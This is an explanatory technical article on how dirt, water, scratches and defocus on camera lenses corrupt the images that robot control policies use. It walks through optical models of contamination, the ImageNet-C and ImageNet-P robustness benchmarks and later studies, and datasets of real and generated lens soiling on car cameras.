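# Dirty, blurred and partly blocked camera lenses in robot control

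## What dirt, water, scratches and defocus do to a robot's camera image

Many robots now use a neural network to choose their next motion from camera images and other readings, such as the angles of their joints. Engineers mostly train and test these networks with clean, well-focused cameras. In a kitchen, a barn or a street, dust, water and grease from fingers can get on the lens, a rough cloth can scratch it, or a knock can shift it out of focus. An image corruption is a change in the picture caused by the camera, its lens or its signal path rather than by the scene. The narrower term lens contamination covers dust, mud, oil, water and condensation on the lens or on the window in front of it.

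Computer vision researchers have long measured how corrupted photographs affect programs that name the object in a picture. Robots add a complication because their actions change what the camera sees next. It is still unclear how far the findings about photographs apply to robots, and when a small flaw in the image ruins a whole task. Most of the evidence on robot arms dates from 2026.

### From an image to a movement

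A robot's policy is the learned function that turns its camera images and other inputs into actions. Some policies build on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of pictures and text, and accept an instruction such as "put the mug on the plate". Roboticists call these vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Improving Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Models by Restoring Corrupted Visual Inputs* (Guarnizo Orjuela, Scappatura and colleagues, 2026) describes their development from RT-2, which wrote its movements as text tokens, to newer models such as π0 and SmolVLA, which generate continuous motion.

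π0 predicts an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from one look at the scene. The robot executes the chunk or only its first part, then the camera takes a new image and the policy predicts the next chunk. That moment is a replan. Between replans the arm moves without consulting the camera, so a smudge that hides the mug's handle at a replan affects every movement until the next one.

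This is closed-loop operation, meaning that each action changes what the camera records next, so an error in one action also changes later images. Scoring a model on stored images is open loop because the model's output doesn't affect the next image. An episode is one attempt at the mug task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the mug ends up on the plate. Researchers with real robots often run few episodes, and with ten of them, a single dropped mug changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

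### The image behind dirty glass

At each pixel, a camera behind dirty glass records a mixture of light from the scene and light from the dirt:

I = T × S + L

The effect of a dirty lens can be modelled as I = T × S + L, where I is the brightness the camera records and S is the brightness it would record through clean glass. T, the transmission, is the share of the scene's light that gets through, from 1 for clean glass down to 0 behind an opaque spot. L is light from elsewhere, such as a lamp or the sun, that the dirt scatters onto the sensor. *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders* (Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues, 2009) uses this model both for lens dirt and for thin obstacles near the camera, such as fences and window shutters. Because the camera focuses on the scene, the dirt is far out of focus, so T and L vary smoothly across the image while S keeps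 its sharp edges. The paper assumes that the scene is sharp, but a robot's view of it may also be blurred, in which case a blurred copy of S replaces S in the model.

They checked the model by projecting a series of shifted checkerboards onto a scene and photographing each one through a dirty lens. A point in a black square sends out no light, so any light the camera recorded there had to come from scattering. For each pixel, the darkest value in the series therefore gives L, and the brightest minus the darkest gives the light that came through from the scene. Each checkerboard lit half of the projector's pixels, so the brightest plus the darkest should equal the pixel's value in a photograph under full white light. The two agreed with a mean error of 0.6%.

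The light a smudge scatters into the image depends on the total light reaching the lens and hardly at all on what lies behind the smudge. The same fingerprint can therefore be harmless under a cloudy sky but ruin a robot's image when a low sun strikes the lens. *Scattering from Particulate Contaminants* describes particles on a camera's optics that scatter sunlight into the image even when the sun is outside the field of view. This simple model fits less well for strong lamps, whose flare runs in particular directions. Gu and colleagues could only partly remove that flare.

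Dirt completely destroys the scene's fine detail only where T is 0. Elsewhere, one can in principle recover the detail by subtracting L and dividing by T, but the division also amplifies the sensor's noise, by a factor of four where a quarter of the light gets through. Gu and colleagues thought total blockage was rarely a problem with lens dirt, because the dirt is so heavily blurred. But their main experiment used a 50 mm f/1.8 lens, whose opening can be almost 28 mm wide. Many robot cameras have openings of a few millimetres, which a fleck of mud can cover completely.

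Software that adds artificial dirt to clean pictures often takes a shortcut. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Get Dirty*, blended clean driving images with generated images of soiling, using a mask m between 0 and 1:

result = (1 − m) × clean image + m × soiled image

Here 1 − m corresponds to T, and the second product corresponds to L. They softened the edges of the mask because real dirt usually has semi-transparent edges. A smudge pasted in this way does not brighten when a lamp comes on, unless the software that generates it models this effect.

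### A grain of dust and a fleck of mud

Willson, Maimone and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used simple geometry to work out the size and darkness of a dust spot for the Mars rovers' cameras, in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses* (2005). Each pixel gathers light through the whole opening of the lens, and that light crosses the front window as a cone about as wide there as the opening. A grain on the window blocks part of the cone and darkens the pixel by the blocked share. The cones of neighbouring pixels cross the window at slightly different places, and the grain darkens every pixel whose cone it touches. If the cone has width c at the window, the grain has width d and the window is a distance w from the lens, the shadow spans an angle of (c + d)/w radians, and a grain smaller than the cone dims the image by at most (d/c)².

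Suppose the lens opening is 2 mm wide and the window sits 30 mm in front of it. A dust grain 0.2 mm across casts a shadow 2.2/30 radians wide, or about 4 degrees, and dims the image there by at most (0.2/2)² = 1%, which is two grey levels on a pixel value of 200. A fleck of mud 3 mm across, wider than the opening, casts a shadow 5/30 radians wide, or about 9.5 degrees. In the central (3 − 2)/30 radians, about 2 degrees, the mud blocks all the light and the image goes black. The mud is dangerous because its shadow is so dark. Although the fleck is fifteen times as wide as the grain, its shadow is only a little more than twice as wide.

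The effect of dirt also depends on how far the window is from the opening. As the window moves closer, the same grain's 1% dimming covers more of the picture, until at the opening it affects every pixel equally. The mud fleck would black out the whole picture there.

Willson and colleagues tested the model's geometry with particles of roughly 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mm on a window in front of a 24 mm lens. At three aperture settings, the model predicted spots 98, 134 and 195 pixels wide, and the photographed spots measured 90–102, 133–135 and 191–203 pixels. The particles varied too much in size to check the spots' darkness in the same way, but the three particle sizes did produce three distinct levels of darkness.

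Whether a faint spot matters depends on the task. During descent to Mars, the rovers' landing system estimated its sideways speed from the shift of the ground between successive images. At some proposed landing sites, the engineers expected ground contrast as low as 0.5%. They simulated dust spots that dimmed the image by 2.6% or more. Such spots stand out more than low-contrast ground and do not move with it. After simulating 1 to 20 grains, the team judged the method robust enough to one or two grains and left it unchanged.

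Dust had less effect on the rovers' stereo cameras, which measure distance by matching a left and a right image. In 3,780 simulated tests with up to 2,000 grains of at most 45 micrometres, dust eliminated no more than 3% of the distance readings. Both rovers later drove with dusty cameras and showed no noticeable loss. These results are reassuring for fine dust, but the software on the Mars missions also rejected inconsistent estimates. A learned policy usually has no such check and outputs an action for whatever image it receives.

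### Grease, drops, mist and scratches

Other contaminants affect the three terms of the image model in different proportions. Defocus, which can occur on a clean lens, can be described the same way.

| Cause | Transmission T | Scene S | Scattered light L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust grain | slightly lower over a wide patch | unchanged | higher in strong light |
| Mud fleck | 0 in the core, rising towards the rim | unchanged | usually small |
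| Oil film or fingerprint | slightly lower | softened | higher |
| Water drop | dark band at the edge | warped and upside down inside the drop | local glints |
| Condensation | lower | blurred over much of the image | much higher, as a pale veil |
| Scratch | almost unchanged | almost unchanged | streaks running out from lamps |
| Defocus | unchanged | blurred, depending on distance | unchanged |

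An oil film is thin and nearly transparent. In *Dirty Glass*, Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2007) treated fats on glass, along with dust and dirt, as an optically thin layer that scatters light. Much of the light that passes through grease changes direction only slightly, so it lands close to its correct position in the image and softens edges. Light deflected at a larger angle lands far away and brightens the dark parts of the image. Veiling glare has a similar effect. *Veiling Glare in High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2007) describes it as the tendency of bright objects to lower contrast across the whole view. The film hides no part of the scene, but it may make a grey gripper hard to distinguish from a grey table behind it.

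Scratches are almost invisible until a lamp shines on them. According to *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020), they cause bright streaks that seem to radiate from the light source, while dust causes a rainbow-like effect. The streaks come from diffraction, as a narrow line across the lens opening spreads the lamp's light into a band at right angles to the line. *Flare7K* (2022) models such patterns by multiplying the clear lens opening by a pattern of opaque dirt and scratches, then taking the Fourier transform, which gives the spread of light on the sensor. A scratched camera may therefore pass a test in even light but fail under a workshop's spotlights.

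A water drop is the one contaminant that a reduced T and an added L plainly can't describe, because it acts as a small lens. *Waterdrop Stereo* (2016) compares each drop to a fisheye lens that warps the scene behind it, and *Raindrop Clarity* (2024) notes that the image inside the drop is upside down. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) adds varying blur and a dark band around the edge. A robot's camera may therefore show a second, upside-down mug where the table should be, which could be worse for a policy than a dark patch. Drops can also put the rest of the image out of focus. In some *Raindrop Clarity* pictures, the camera focused on drops on a glass plate 5 to 25 cm away, leaving the background blurred.

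Sources disagree somewhat about how much harm one drop does. Zhang, Carballo and colleagues (2021) write in *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* that a single drop can easily incapacitate a camera of any resolution, though they illustrate the point with pictures from Ouster, which makes laser scanners that compete with cameras. Uřičář and colleagues show a milder case, in which software still detected a bus behind a large drop but failed to mark the road surface correctly in the same region. The Mars dust geometry suggests why both can be right. A 3 mm drop on a window 30 mm from the lens affects less than 10 degrees of the view, while the same drop on the lens itself can affect nearly all of it.

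Condensation consists of many tiny drops, each too small to form a noticeable picture of its own. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey by Zhang and colleagues of cameras at railway crossings, lists it among the effects of fog. It is just as likely to form on a cold robot that moves from a refrigerated store into humid air. It covers the whole view, so the policy has no clean part of the image to use. It clears by itself as the glass warms, and Zhang and colleagues mention heaters that speed this up. Snow can be harder to clear because, they report, it melts on the glass into slush, which can freeze again into an opaque layer.

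### Defocus

Defocus blurs S but does not change T or L. Potmesil and Chakravarty (1981), in *A Lens and Aperture Camera Model for Synthetic Image Generation*, brought the effect into computer graphics by replacing the pinhole camera with a lens that has a real opening. A pinhole camera makes everything equally sharp, but such a lens focuses only points at one distance and spreads every other point into a disc.

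A lens with a focal length of 4 mm at f/2 has an opening 2 mm wide, as in the dust example, because the f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the opening. A lens focuses at distance s when the sensor sits a distance s′ behind it, where 1/s + 1/s′ = 1/f and f is the focal length. With the focus at 1 m, s′ is 4.016 mm. Light from a point on a mug 0.3 m away comes together 4.054 mm behind the lens, which is 0.038 mm behind the sensor. The cone of light is 2 mm wide at the lens and 2 × 0.038/4.054 mm, or about 19 micrometres, wide at the sensor. On pixels of 3 micrometres, the point becomes a blur disc about 6 pixels wide.

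This blur is plainly visible in the full image. But many policies work on small images, and if the software shrinks an image from 1,280 pixels wide to 224, the blur shrinks to about 1 pixel, or about 2 if the software first crops a 720-pixel-high frame to a square. A person who inspects the full-size image can therefore overestimate the danger of mild defocus to the robot. The mud fleck still takes up the same share of the picture in the smaller image. On the same camera, its shadow covers about 39 of the 224 pixels, with a black core of about 8.

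At closer range the blur grows quickly. With the focus still at 1 m, an object at 10 cm gives a blur disc about 72 micrometres across, or 24 pixels, which becomes 4 pixels when the image is shrunk. That is enough to blur the rim of a mug into the plate behind it. A camera can also go out of focus with use. According to Zhang and colleagues, a slight change in the shape or position of a sensor's housing may be enough to cause this.

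A smaller lens opening prevents much of this defocus. *Mars exploration rover engineering cameras* gives f-numbers from 12 to 20 for the rovers' cameras, and the hazard cameras, at f/15, kept everything from 10 cm to infinity in focus. However, a smaller opening also makes dust on the lens more visible. At f/8 the 4 mm lens has an opening of 0.5 mm, and the blur disc shrinks to a quarter of its width. The 0.2 mm grain that dimmed a patch of the image by 1% now dims a smaller patch by up to 16%. The sensor also receives only a sixteenth of the light.

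### Blocked at the lens or blocked in the scene

A mug can disappear from the image because a cereal box stands in front of it or because there is mud on the lens. A policy may not be able to distinguish the two from a single frame. Guarnizo Orjuela and colleagues point out that a robot can deal with the cereal box by active perception, which means moving its camera to a better viewpoint. This does not work for a lens-side occlusion, where something on or near the lens blocks part of the view, because the blocked patch stays at the same place in the image when the camera moves.

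A patch of dirt on the lens shadows the same part of every image, but a mug hidden behind it can come into view. If the camera turns by more than the width of the shadow, the mug reappears and the shadow covers another part of the scene. *Let's See Clearly* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cleans up video from moving cameras this way, using several frames to fill in what the dirt has spoiled in one. A policy that receives only the current image cannot do this, and a camera on a fixed stand gets no new view of a still scene.

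Lens dirt is a persistent corruption, meaning that it stays the same from frame to frame, while electronic noise changes. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026), a test kit for robots that map their surroundings by camera, simulates lens dirt as dark, out-of-focus spots that stay the same throughout a sequence. Real dirt is a little less constant. Uřičář and colleagues observe that mud dries in place while water and foam move across the lens. Dust also comes and goes over weeks. *Characterisation of deposited dust particles on Mars insight lander Instrument Context Camera* (2023) found that most of the dust that the landing left on the lens of NASA's InSight lander was gone within 70 Martian days.

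Robot arms often have one camera viewing the whole table and another on the wrist, just behind the gripper. The two-armed robot in *StableVLA* (2026) has a camera on its head and one on each wrist, and its tasks include pouring water. A wrist camera works close to whatever the gripper touches, so it gets more splashes and crumbs, and objects can easily come too close for it to focus. However, dirt on the lens hides less of a nearby object. The black core behind the 3 mm mud fleck hides a spot about 35 mm wide at 1 m, enough to cover the handle of a mug, but only about 5 mm wide at 10 cm.

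## The ImageNet-C benchmark for image classifiers

Knowing how a smudge changes an image isn't enough to predict how it will affect a neural network's output. Much of the research on these effects uses image classifiers, which assign one label, such as "coffee mug", to a whole photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the standard test. Roboticists have since used its image corruptions for navigation in RobustNav and for robot arms in *StableVLA*.

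### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its usual version has 1,000 classes, and researchers score a trained network on 50,000 validation images that were not used in training. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote software that corrupts these validation images in fifteen ways. Three add noise, and four blur the image as defocus, frosted glass, camera motion or zooming would. Another four imitate the weather by adding snow, frost or fog, or by changing the brightness. The last four change the contrast, stretch small regions, reduce the resolution or compress the file as a JPEG.

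Each corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every photograph. The severities have no common unit, so fog and defocus at severity 3 are each at the middle of their own scale but are not necessarily equally severe.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers to use the corrupted images only for testing, because training on simulated fog could raise a network's score for fog without helping it handle any other kind of damage. They also distinguish their test from research on adversarial attacks, which looks for the small change to an image that is most likely to fool a particular network. ImageNet-C measures average performance under damage that happens by accident, as dirt on a lens does.

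### The corruption error

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a network from 2012, mislabels 56.5% of images with altered brightness but 92.3% of images with impulse noise, averaged over the five severities. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by AlexNet's:

corruption error = (network's error rates summed over the five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates summed over the five severities)

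The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over the fifteen corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. But a network can achieve a low mCE simply by labelling all images better, including the clean ones. The relative corruption error therefore first subtracts the clean error rate, so that only the additional errors count:

relative corruption error = (network's summed error rates − 5 × its clean error rate) / (the same difference for AlexNet)

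Take defocus blur and ResNet-50, a network from 2015. AlexNet mislabels 82.0% of the defocused images on average. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 75%, which means that it mislabels about 0.75 × 82.0 = 61.5% of them. On clean images, AlexNet mislabels 43.5% and ResNet-50 23.9%. With averages in place of sums, which gives the same ratio, the relative corruption error is

(61.5 − 23.9) / (82.0 − 43.5) = 37.6 / 38.5 = 98%

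Hendrycks and Dietterich report 97%, and the small difference comes from rounding. ResNet-50 makes a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on defocused images, but the blur raises both networks' error rates by almost the same number of percentage points.

### From AlexNet to ResNet

The results for the other corruptions were similar. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they did better on all images.

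| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

This conclusion depends partly on measuring the drop in accuracy by subtraction. AlexNet classifies 56.5% of the clean images correctly and ResNet-50 76.1%. With defocus blur, AlexNet loses 38.5 of its 56.5 points, or 68%, while ResNet-50 loses 37.6 of its 76.1 points, or 49%. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50's loss is clearly smaller, which makes it the more robust network by that measure. Someone who wants to know how often a system works with a blurred camera may care more about the plain error rate than about either comparison.

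The last two rows of the table also limit the conclusion. ResNeXt-50 is only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its mCE is 8.5 points lower. Two networks with almost equal accuracy on clean images can therefore differ a good deal on corrupted ones.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also tried removing noise from the images before classification, which raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that denoising removed fine detail from images without noise, and that this increased the error more than denoising the noisy images reduced it.

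### How the software makes blur and spatter

To simulate defocus, the ImageNet-C software replaces each pixel with an average over a disc around it. The disc is the same for every colour and across the whole picture, as Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) point out in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, whereas real defocus depends on the distance to the object.

The effect of blur also depends on whether it is added before or after the image is resized. PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a package with the benchmark's software, takes images that are already 224 by 224 pixels, so the blur doesn't shrink as it does when a robot's camera frame is resized. A 10-pixel blur disc is therefore far more harmful in ImageNet-C than in a robot's full-size camera frame. Müller and colleagues regard the strongest defocus settings as an upper limit on the blur that would affect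 an entire real image.

*MNIST-C* (2019), which adapts many of ImageNet-C's corruptions to pictures of handwritten digits, describes frosted-glass blur as shuffling pixels within small neighbourhoods. This makes the image look grainy, which an oil film probably would not do because it spreads light smoothly. A good score on frosted-glass blur is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can handle a greasy lens.

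Spatter is the corruption most like a dirty lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe it as rain or mud that can block the view, and *MNIST-C* describes it as randomly generated splotches that hide small regions of the image. It belongs to an extra set of four, with speckle noise, Gaussian blur and altered colour saturation, which researchers may use to tune their methods before testing them on the main fifteen. The mCE leaves spatter out, so a network could fail badly on it and still have an excellent score. The main fifteen include frost, which imitates ice crystals on a lens or window, but not mud or water drops.

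Müller and colleagues report results for spatter as well. They trained a DenseNet161 network on 100 ImageNet classes, and it labelled 79.2% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy on corrupted images was as follows:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 55.5% | 46.8% | 32.0% | 21.2% | 14.5% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 61.3% | 51.3% | 36.6% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
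| Spatter | 75.7% | 65.3% | 51.4% | 39.6% | 27.6% |

The mildest spatter lowered accuracy by only 3.5 points, and the mildest defocus by almost 24. The severity scales for the two were not matched, so these figures don't show that mud is less dangerous than poor focus. The difference is consistent with the task, though, because a classifier can often recognise a mug from the half that remains visible, while blur removes fine detail from the whole image.

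### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

Because ImageNet-C consists of single images, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second test, ImageNet-P, from sequences of more than 30 frames. Each sequence begins with a clean photograph, which changes very slightly from frame to frame. The ten types of change include sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time, tilting it, rotating it, resizing it, brightening it and adding snow.

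The score is the flip probability, the share of steps at which the network changes its label:

flip probability = (pairs of neighbouring frames with different labels) / (all pairs of neighbouring frames)

In the noise sequences, every frame is the clean photograph with fresh noise, so the prediction for each frame is compared with the prediction for the clean photograph rather than the previous frame. Dividing a classifier's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate.

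For ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the flip probability was 15.6% when the picture slowly changed size. At that rate, the label changes between four and five times over 30 steps, although a person would recognise the object throughout. Newer networks were steadier than AlexNet, and ResNet-50's average flip rate was 58%. Steadier networks were not always more accurate on corrupted images. VGG-19 changed its labels less often than ResNet-18 but had a higher mCE.

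The flip probability ignores whether the label is correct, so a network that gave every frame the same label would have a perfect score. This matters for dirty lenses because a smudge persists across frames. If it makes the network mistake a mug for a bowl in one frame, it may well do so in the next, and the flip probability would not count the repeated error.

### When training on altered images helps

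Many methods for improving ImageNet-C scores use data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images. Researchers usually leave out alterations that also appear in the test, but *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution isn't enough. In one experiment, networks trained on geometrically altered images did much better on motion blur, although none had trained on it. Some of the altered images consisted of several shifted copies laid over each other, which looks a lot like motion blur.

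Mintun and colleagues then measured this resemblance by passing altered images through a trained network and recording how far each alteration moved the network's internal representation of them. The distance from a test corruption to the most similar training alteration predicted the error well, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

The team also built a new test from ten corruptions that resembled those of ImageNet-C as little as possible. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same error on both tests, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. The best augmentation method, a combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, had an error of 41.0% on ImageNet-C but 48.3% on the new test. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, went from 49.3% to 56.6%, losing nearly all its advantage over the ordinary ResNet-50.

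Augmentation brings some general benefit, and the best method kept more than half of its gain, but the ImageNet-C score exaggerates this benefit. Mintun and colleagues suggest that glare might defeat a driving system with good benchmark results, though they did not test this. The concern is plausible for dirty lenses, since none of the fifteen main corruptions models the light that a smudge scatters when a lamp shines on it.

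### Discs and real lenses

Even accuracy on one kind of blur can be a poor predictor of accuracy on another. Real lenses seldom spread a point of light into an even disc, as ImageNet-C's defocus blur does. Astigmatism stretches the point in one direction, coma gives it a comet-like tail, and many lenses add coloured fringes. Müller and colleagues built OpticsBench to test classifiers on such blur. They matched its strength to ImageNet-C's disc blur at each severity, then tested 70 networks on both.

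If the disc were a good substitute for real lens blur, the networks would rank in nearly the same order on both tests. Müller and colleagues measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, and found an average of 0.276. If no networks tie, this means that only about 64% of pairs keep their order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some of the swaps may involve networks with almost equal scores, so the figure doesn't show how much performance a buyer would lose by choosing the top network on the wrong test.

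Their training experiment supports Mintun and colleagues' finding. They retrained DenseNet161 on images blurred by the OpticsBench patterns, and the benefit shrank as the test corruption became less like the training images. At severity 3, accuracy rose by 30.2 points on astigmatism, which was in the training images, by 18.5 points on disc-shaped defocus, which was not, and by only 5.6 points on spatter.

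Müller, Braun and Keuper (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification and Object Detection*, later added the blur of 100 real lenses selected from 718 designs. They tested more than 70 models and again found that the disc predicts robustness only weakly. All these lenses are clean, so OpticsBench doesn't cover the blur that dirt would add.

### From corrupted images to natural ones

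Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether networks that resist artificial corruption also do well on new, unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they defined effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new images − accuracy expected from the network's score on the standard images

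Suppose one network scores 90% on the standard images and 76% on the new ones, while another scores 80% and 75%. The first is slightly more accurate on the new images, but it lost 14 points and the second lost only 5. Effective robustness measures whether each network did better on the new images than expected from its standard accuracy, based on a curve fitted to ordinary networks.

The main comparison used ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers had collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural test sets, and the gains were small and inconsistent.

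This is a good reason not to treat an ImageNet-C score as a general measure of reliability, but it is weaker evidence about dirty lenses, because ImageNetV2 contains new photographs rather than photographs taken through dirty lenses. Mintun and colleagues note that another study of real photographs reached the opposite conclusion. They suggest that performance carries over only when the artificial damage resembles the real damage. On that view, simulated mud could be a useful test if the network responds to it much as it does to real mud.

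Taori and colleagues also used real video, which is closer to what a robot sees. They scored each network by its worst prediction among neighbouring frames that look nearly identical to a person. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were steadier across these frames, and on one video collection they scored an average of 6.7 points higher than expected from their clean accuracy. But the ResNet-50 networks with this training made more mistakes overall, and were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than those without it.

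### Newer vision models

The networks in these experiments are now old. Current systems often use a large vision encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) that other software can use to label the image or answer questions about it. Vision-language-action models also contain such an encoder, so its weaknesses may carry over to a robot.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of everyday image change, including JPEG compression and altered brightness or contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust, as the changes shifted their embeddings and reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used them. Scale alone evidently does not make models robust, even to changes much milder than mud on the lens.

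*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports more favourable results for models that answer questions about images. They coped fairly well with many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets already contain many imperfect pictures, but noise, motion blur, defocus and snow still caused more trouble. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Liu and colleagues measured changes in the embedding, which can shift without changing the final answer, while *Response Wide Shut?* also examined the answers.

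A model's answers can also stay stable when an image is corrupted because the model makes little use of the image. In *Response Wide Shut?*, corruption degraded the models' answers less than it degraded their internal representations, but even without corruption the models did not use the information in those representations very well when answering. A robot that has memorised where the mug usually stands could be little affected by a worse image for the same reason.

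*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. The encoder's architecture strongly affected its sensitivity to blur. Another study in the same summary found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness, so a robot builder can't assume that the most accurate encoder will best tolerate a defocused camera. These newer studies use different models, corruptions and scores from the table that runs from AlexNet to ResNeXt, so their results can't be added to it.

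### What changes when the network controls a robot

ImageNet-C tests classifiers on 50,000 unrelated photographs, but a robot repeatedly sees the same table through the same smudge. The same error rate per image can therefore give very different results over an episode. Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake on 10% of corrupted images and replans 20 times per episode. If the mistakes are independent, about 12% of episodes (0.9^20) will have no serious mistakes. If the smudge instead causes a serious mistake on every image in one episode out of ten and on none in the others, 90% of episodes will be free of them.

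A class label stays correct when the object moves a little. In ImageNet-P, the ideal network gives the same label while the photograph slides across the frame, and one of the ImageNet-C corruptions stretches parts of the image without changing the correct answer. To grasp an object, however, a robot must locate it accurately. If an image 224 pixels wide shows one metre of table, an error of 5 pixels misplaces a mug by about 22 mm, which may be enough for the gripper to miss the handle. A robot can sometimes tolerate errors that count against a classifier. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for cups and coffee mugs, but a robot that confuses them can still pick up either.

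ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P are both open-loop tests, so they do not measure how a robot's errors change what its camera sees next. A robot that reaches too far to the left of a mug may then see the handle clearly and correct its course, or it may knock the mug over and face a scene that never appeared in its training.

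## Datasets of real mud, water and condensation on lenses

Software adds the spatter in ImageNet-C to finished photographs. To measure the effect of real dirt, researchers need two pictures of the same scene, one through a dirty lens and one through a clean lens, so that any difference in a network's output comes from the dirt. Such pairs are hard to obtain because moving scenes change. For example, a car that drives down a street again with a clean lens meets different traffic in different light.

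### Two pictures of one scene

Uřičář and colleagues describe how engineers at Valeo, a car parts supplier, put random patterns of dirt on the lens of a wide-angle parking camera, had drivers take the car out for a while, and repeated the process several times. The recordings showed real dirt in real traffic, but the team had no clean versions of the same images, so they could not use the recordings to measure how much harm the dirt did.

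One way to collect matching wet and dry images is to film with two lenses at once. *I Can See Clearly Now* used a stereo camera, with one lens kept dry while water ran over the other. *Generating Clear Images From Images With Distortions Caused by Adverse Weather* (2022) reports that the resulting dataset has about 50,000 image pairs. The two lenses film the same traffic from slightly different positions, so the images have to be aligned afterwards.

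Other researchers used still scenes. *Seeing through Unclear Glass* (2025) used a camera on a tripod to photograph a still scene through each of two identical glass plates, one clean and one dirty, placed 3 to 12 cm from the lens. *Rainy screens* (2020) moves data collection indoors, at the cost of some image quality, and suggests collecting real mud on a rolling clear film. Still scenes allow a precise comparison, but they leave out most of what happens in front of a moving car or a working robot arm.

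### Labelling dirt on car cameras

Valeo's first aim was to detect dirt so that the car could wash its own lenses. In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) kept every tenth frame of short recordings, which gave them 76,448 images. Annotators roughly outlined the dirt and marked each patch as opaque if nobody could tell what lay behind it, or transparent if the scene was blurred or distorted but its colours were still recognisable. Water can be opaque by this definition, and it often was in the team's recordings. The team also found that water dripping slowly onto a lens, as in the stereo recordings, did not reproduce the hard splash of raindrops on a moving car.

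The network predicted whether each whole image contained opaque dirt and whether it contained transparent dirt. The error was the average number of wrong predictions per test image. In a second experiment, the network classified tiles of 64 by 64 pixels. Depending on the camera, it detected 98.9% to 99.9% of the dirty tiles, but 29% to 41% of the tiles it flagged were false alarms. False alarms matter because each unnecessary wash uses water from a small tank.

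SoilingNet's only grades of severity were opaque and transparent. *SoildNet* (Das, 2019) labelled each tile with the class that filled most of it, and its network recognised 93% of opaque tiles but only 60% of transparent ones. Labelling by the largest class also discards a lot of information. *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a tile that a network scores as 47% clean, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque. The tile counts as clean, although the dirty classes add up to 53%.

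Their alternative was to predict the coverage of each class:

coverage of a class = (pixels of the tile that belong to the class) / (all pixels of the tile)

The four coverages in a tile add up to 1. The team collected 105,987 images, calculated the coverages from the annotators' outlines, and trained a small network to predict them directly. Its typical error for each class was about 0.1, or ten percentage points of coverage.

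Coverage is more informative than a single label, but its accuracy depends on the outlines. Das and colleagues report that annotators often disagreed about whether a patch was transparent or semi-transparent, particularly at its edges. When the network assigned one class per tile, it labelled 24% of the transparent tiles as semi-transparent and 17% as opaque. It also misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt. Software that draws spatter avoids the disagreements between annotators because the changed pixels are known exactly.

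### Generated mud

In *Let's Get Dirty*, Uřičář and colleagues added generated dirt to clean images to measure the harm it does. They trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators that learn to turn clean pictures into dirty ones and back without matched training pairs. A second network located the dirt in each generated image, and they blended only that part into the clean original. This gave them 10,000 matched pairs that differed only where there was dirt.

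They tested the effect on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel with a class such as road or car. The usual score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels correctly given the class) / (pixels that belong to the class or were given it)

If a mug fills 1,000 pixels and a network marks 900 pixels as mug, 800 of them correctly, the IoU is 800/(1,000 + 900 − 800), or 73%. The mean IoU averages this over all classes.

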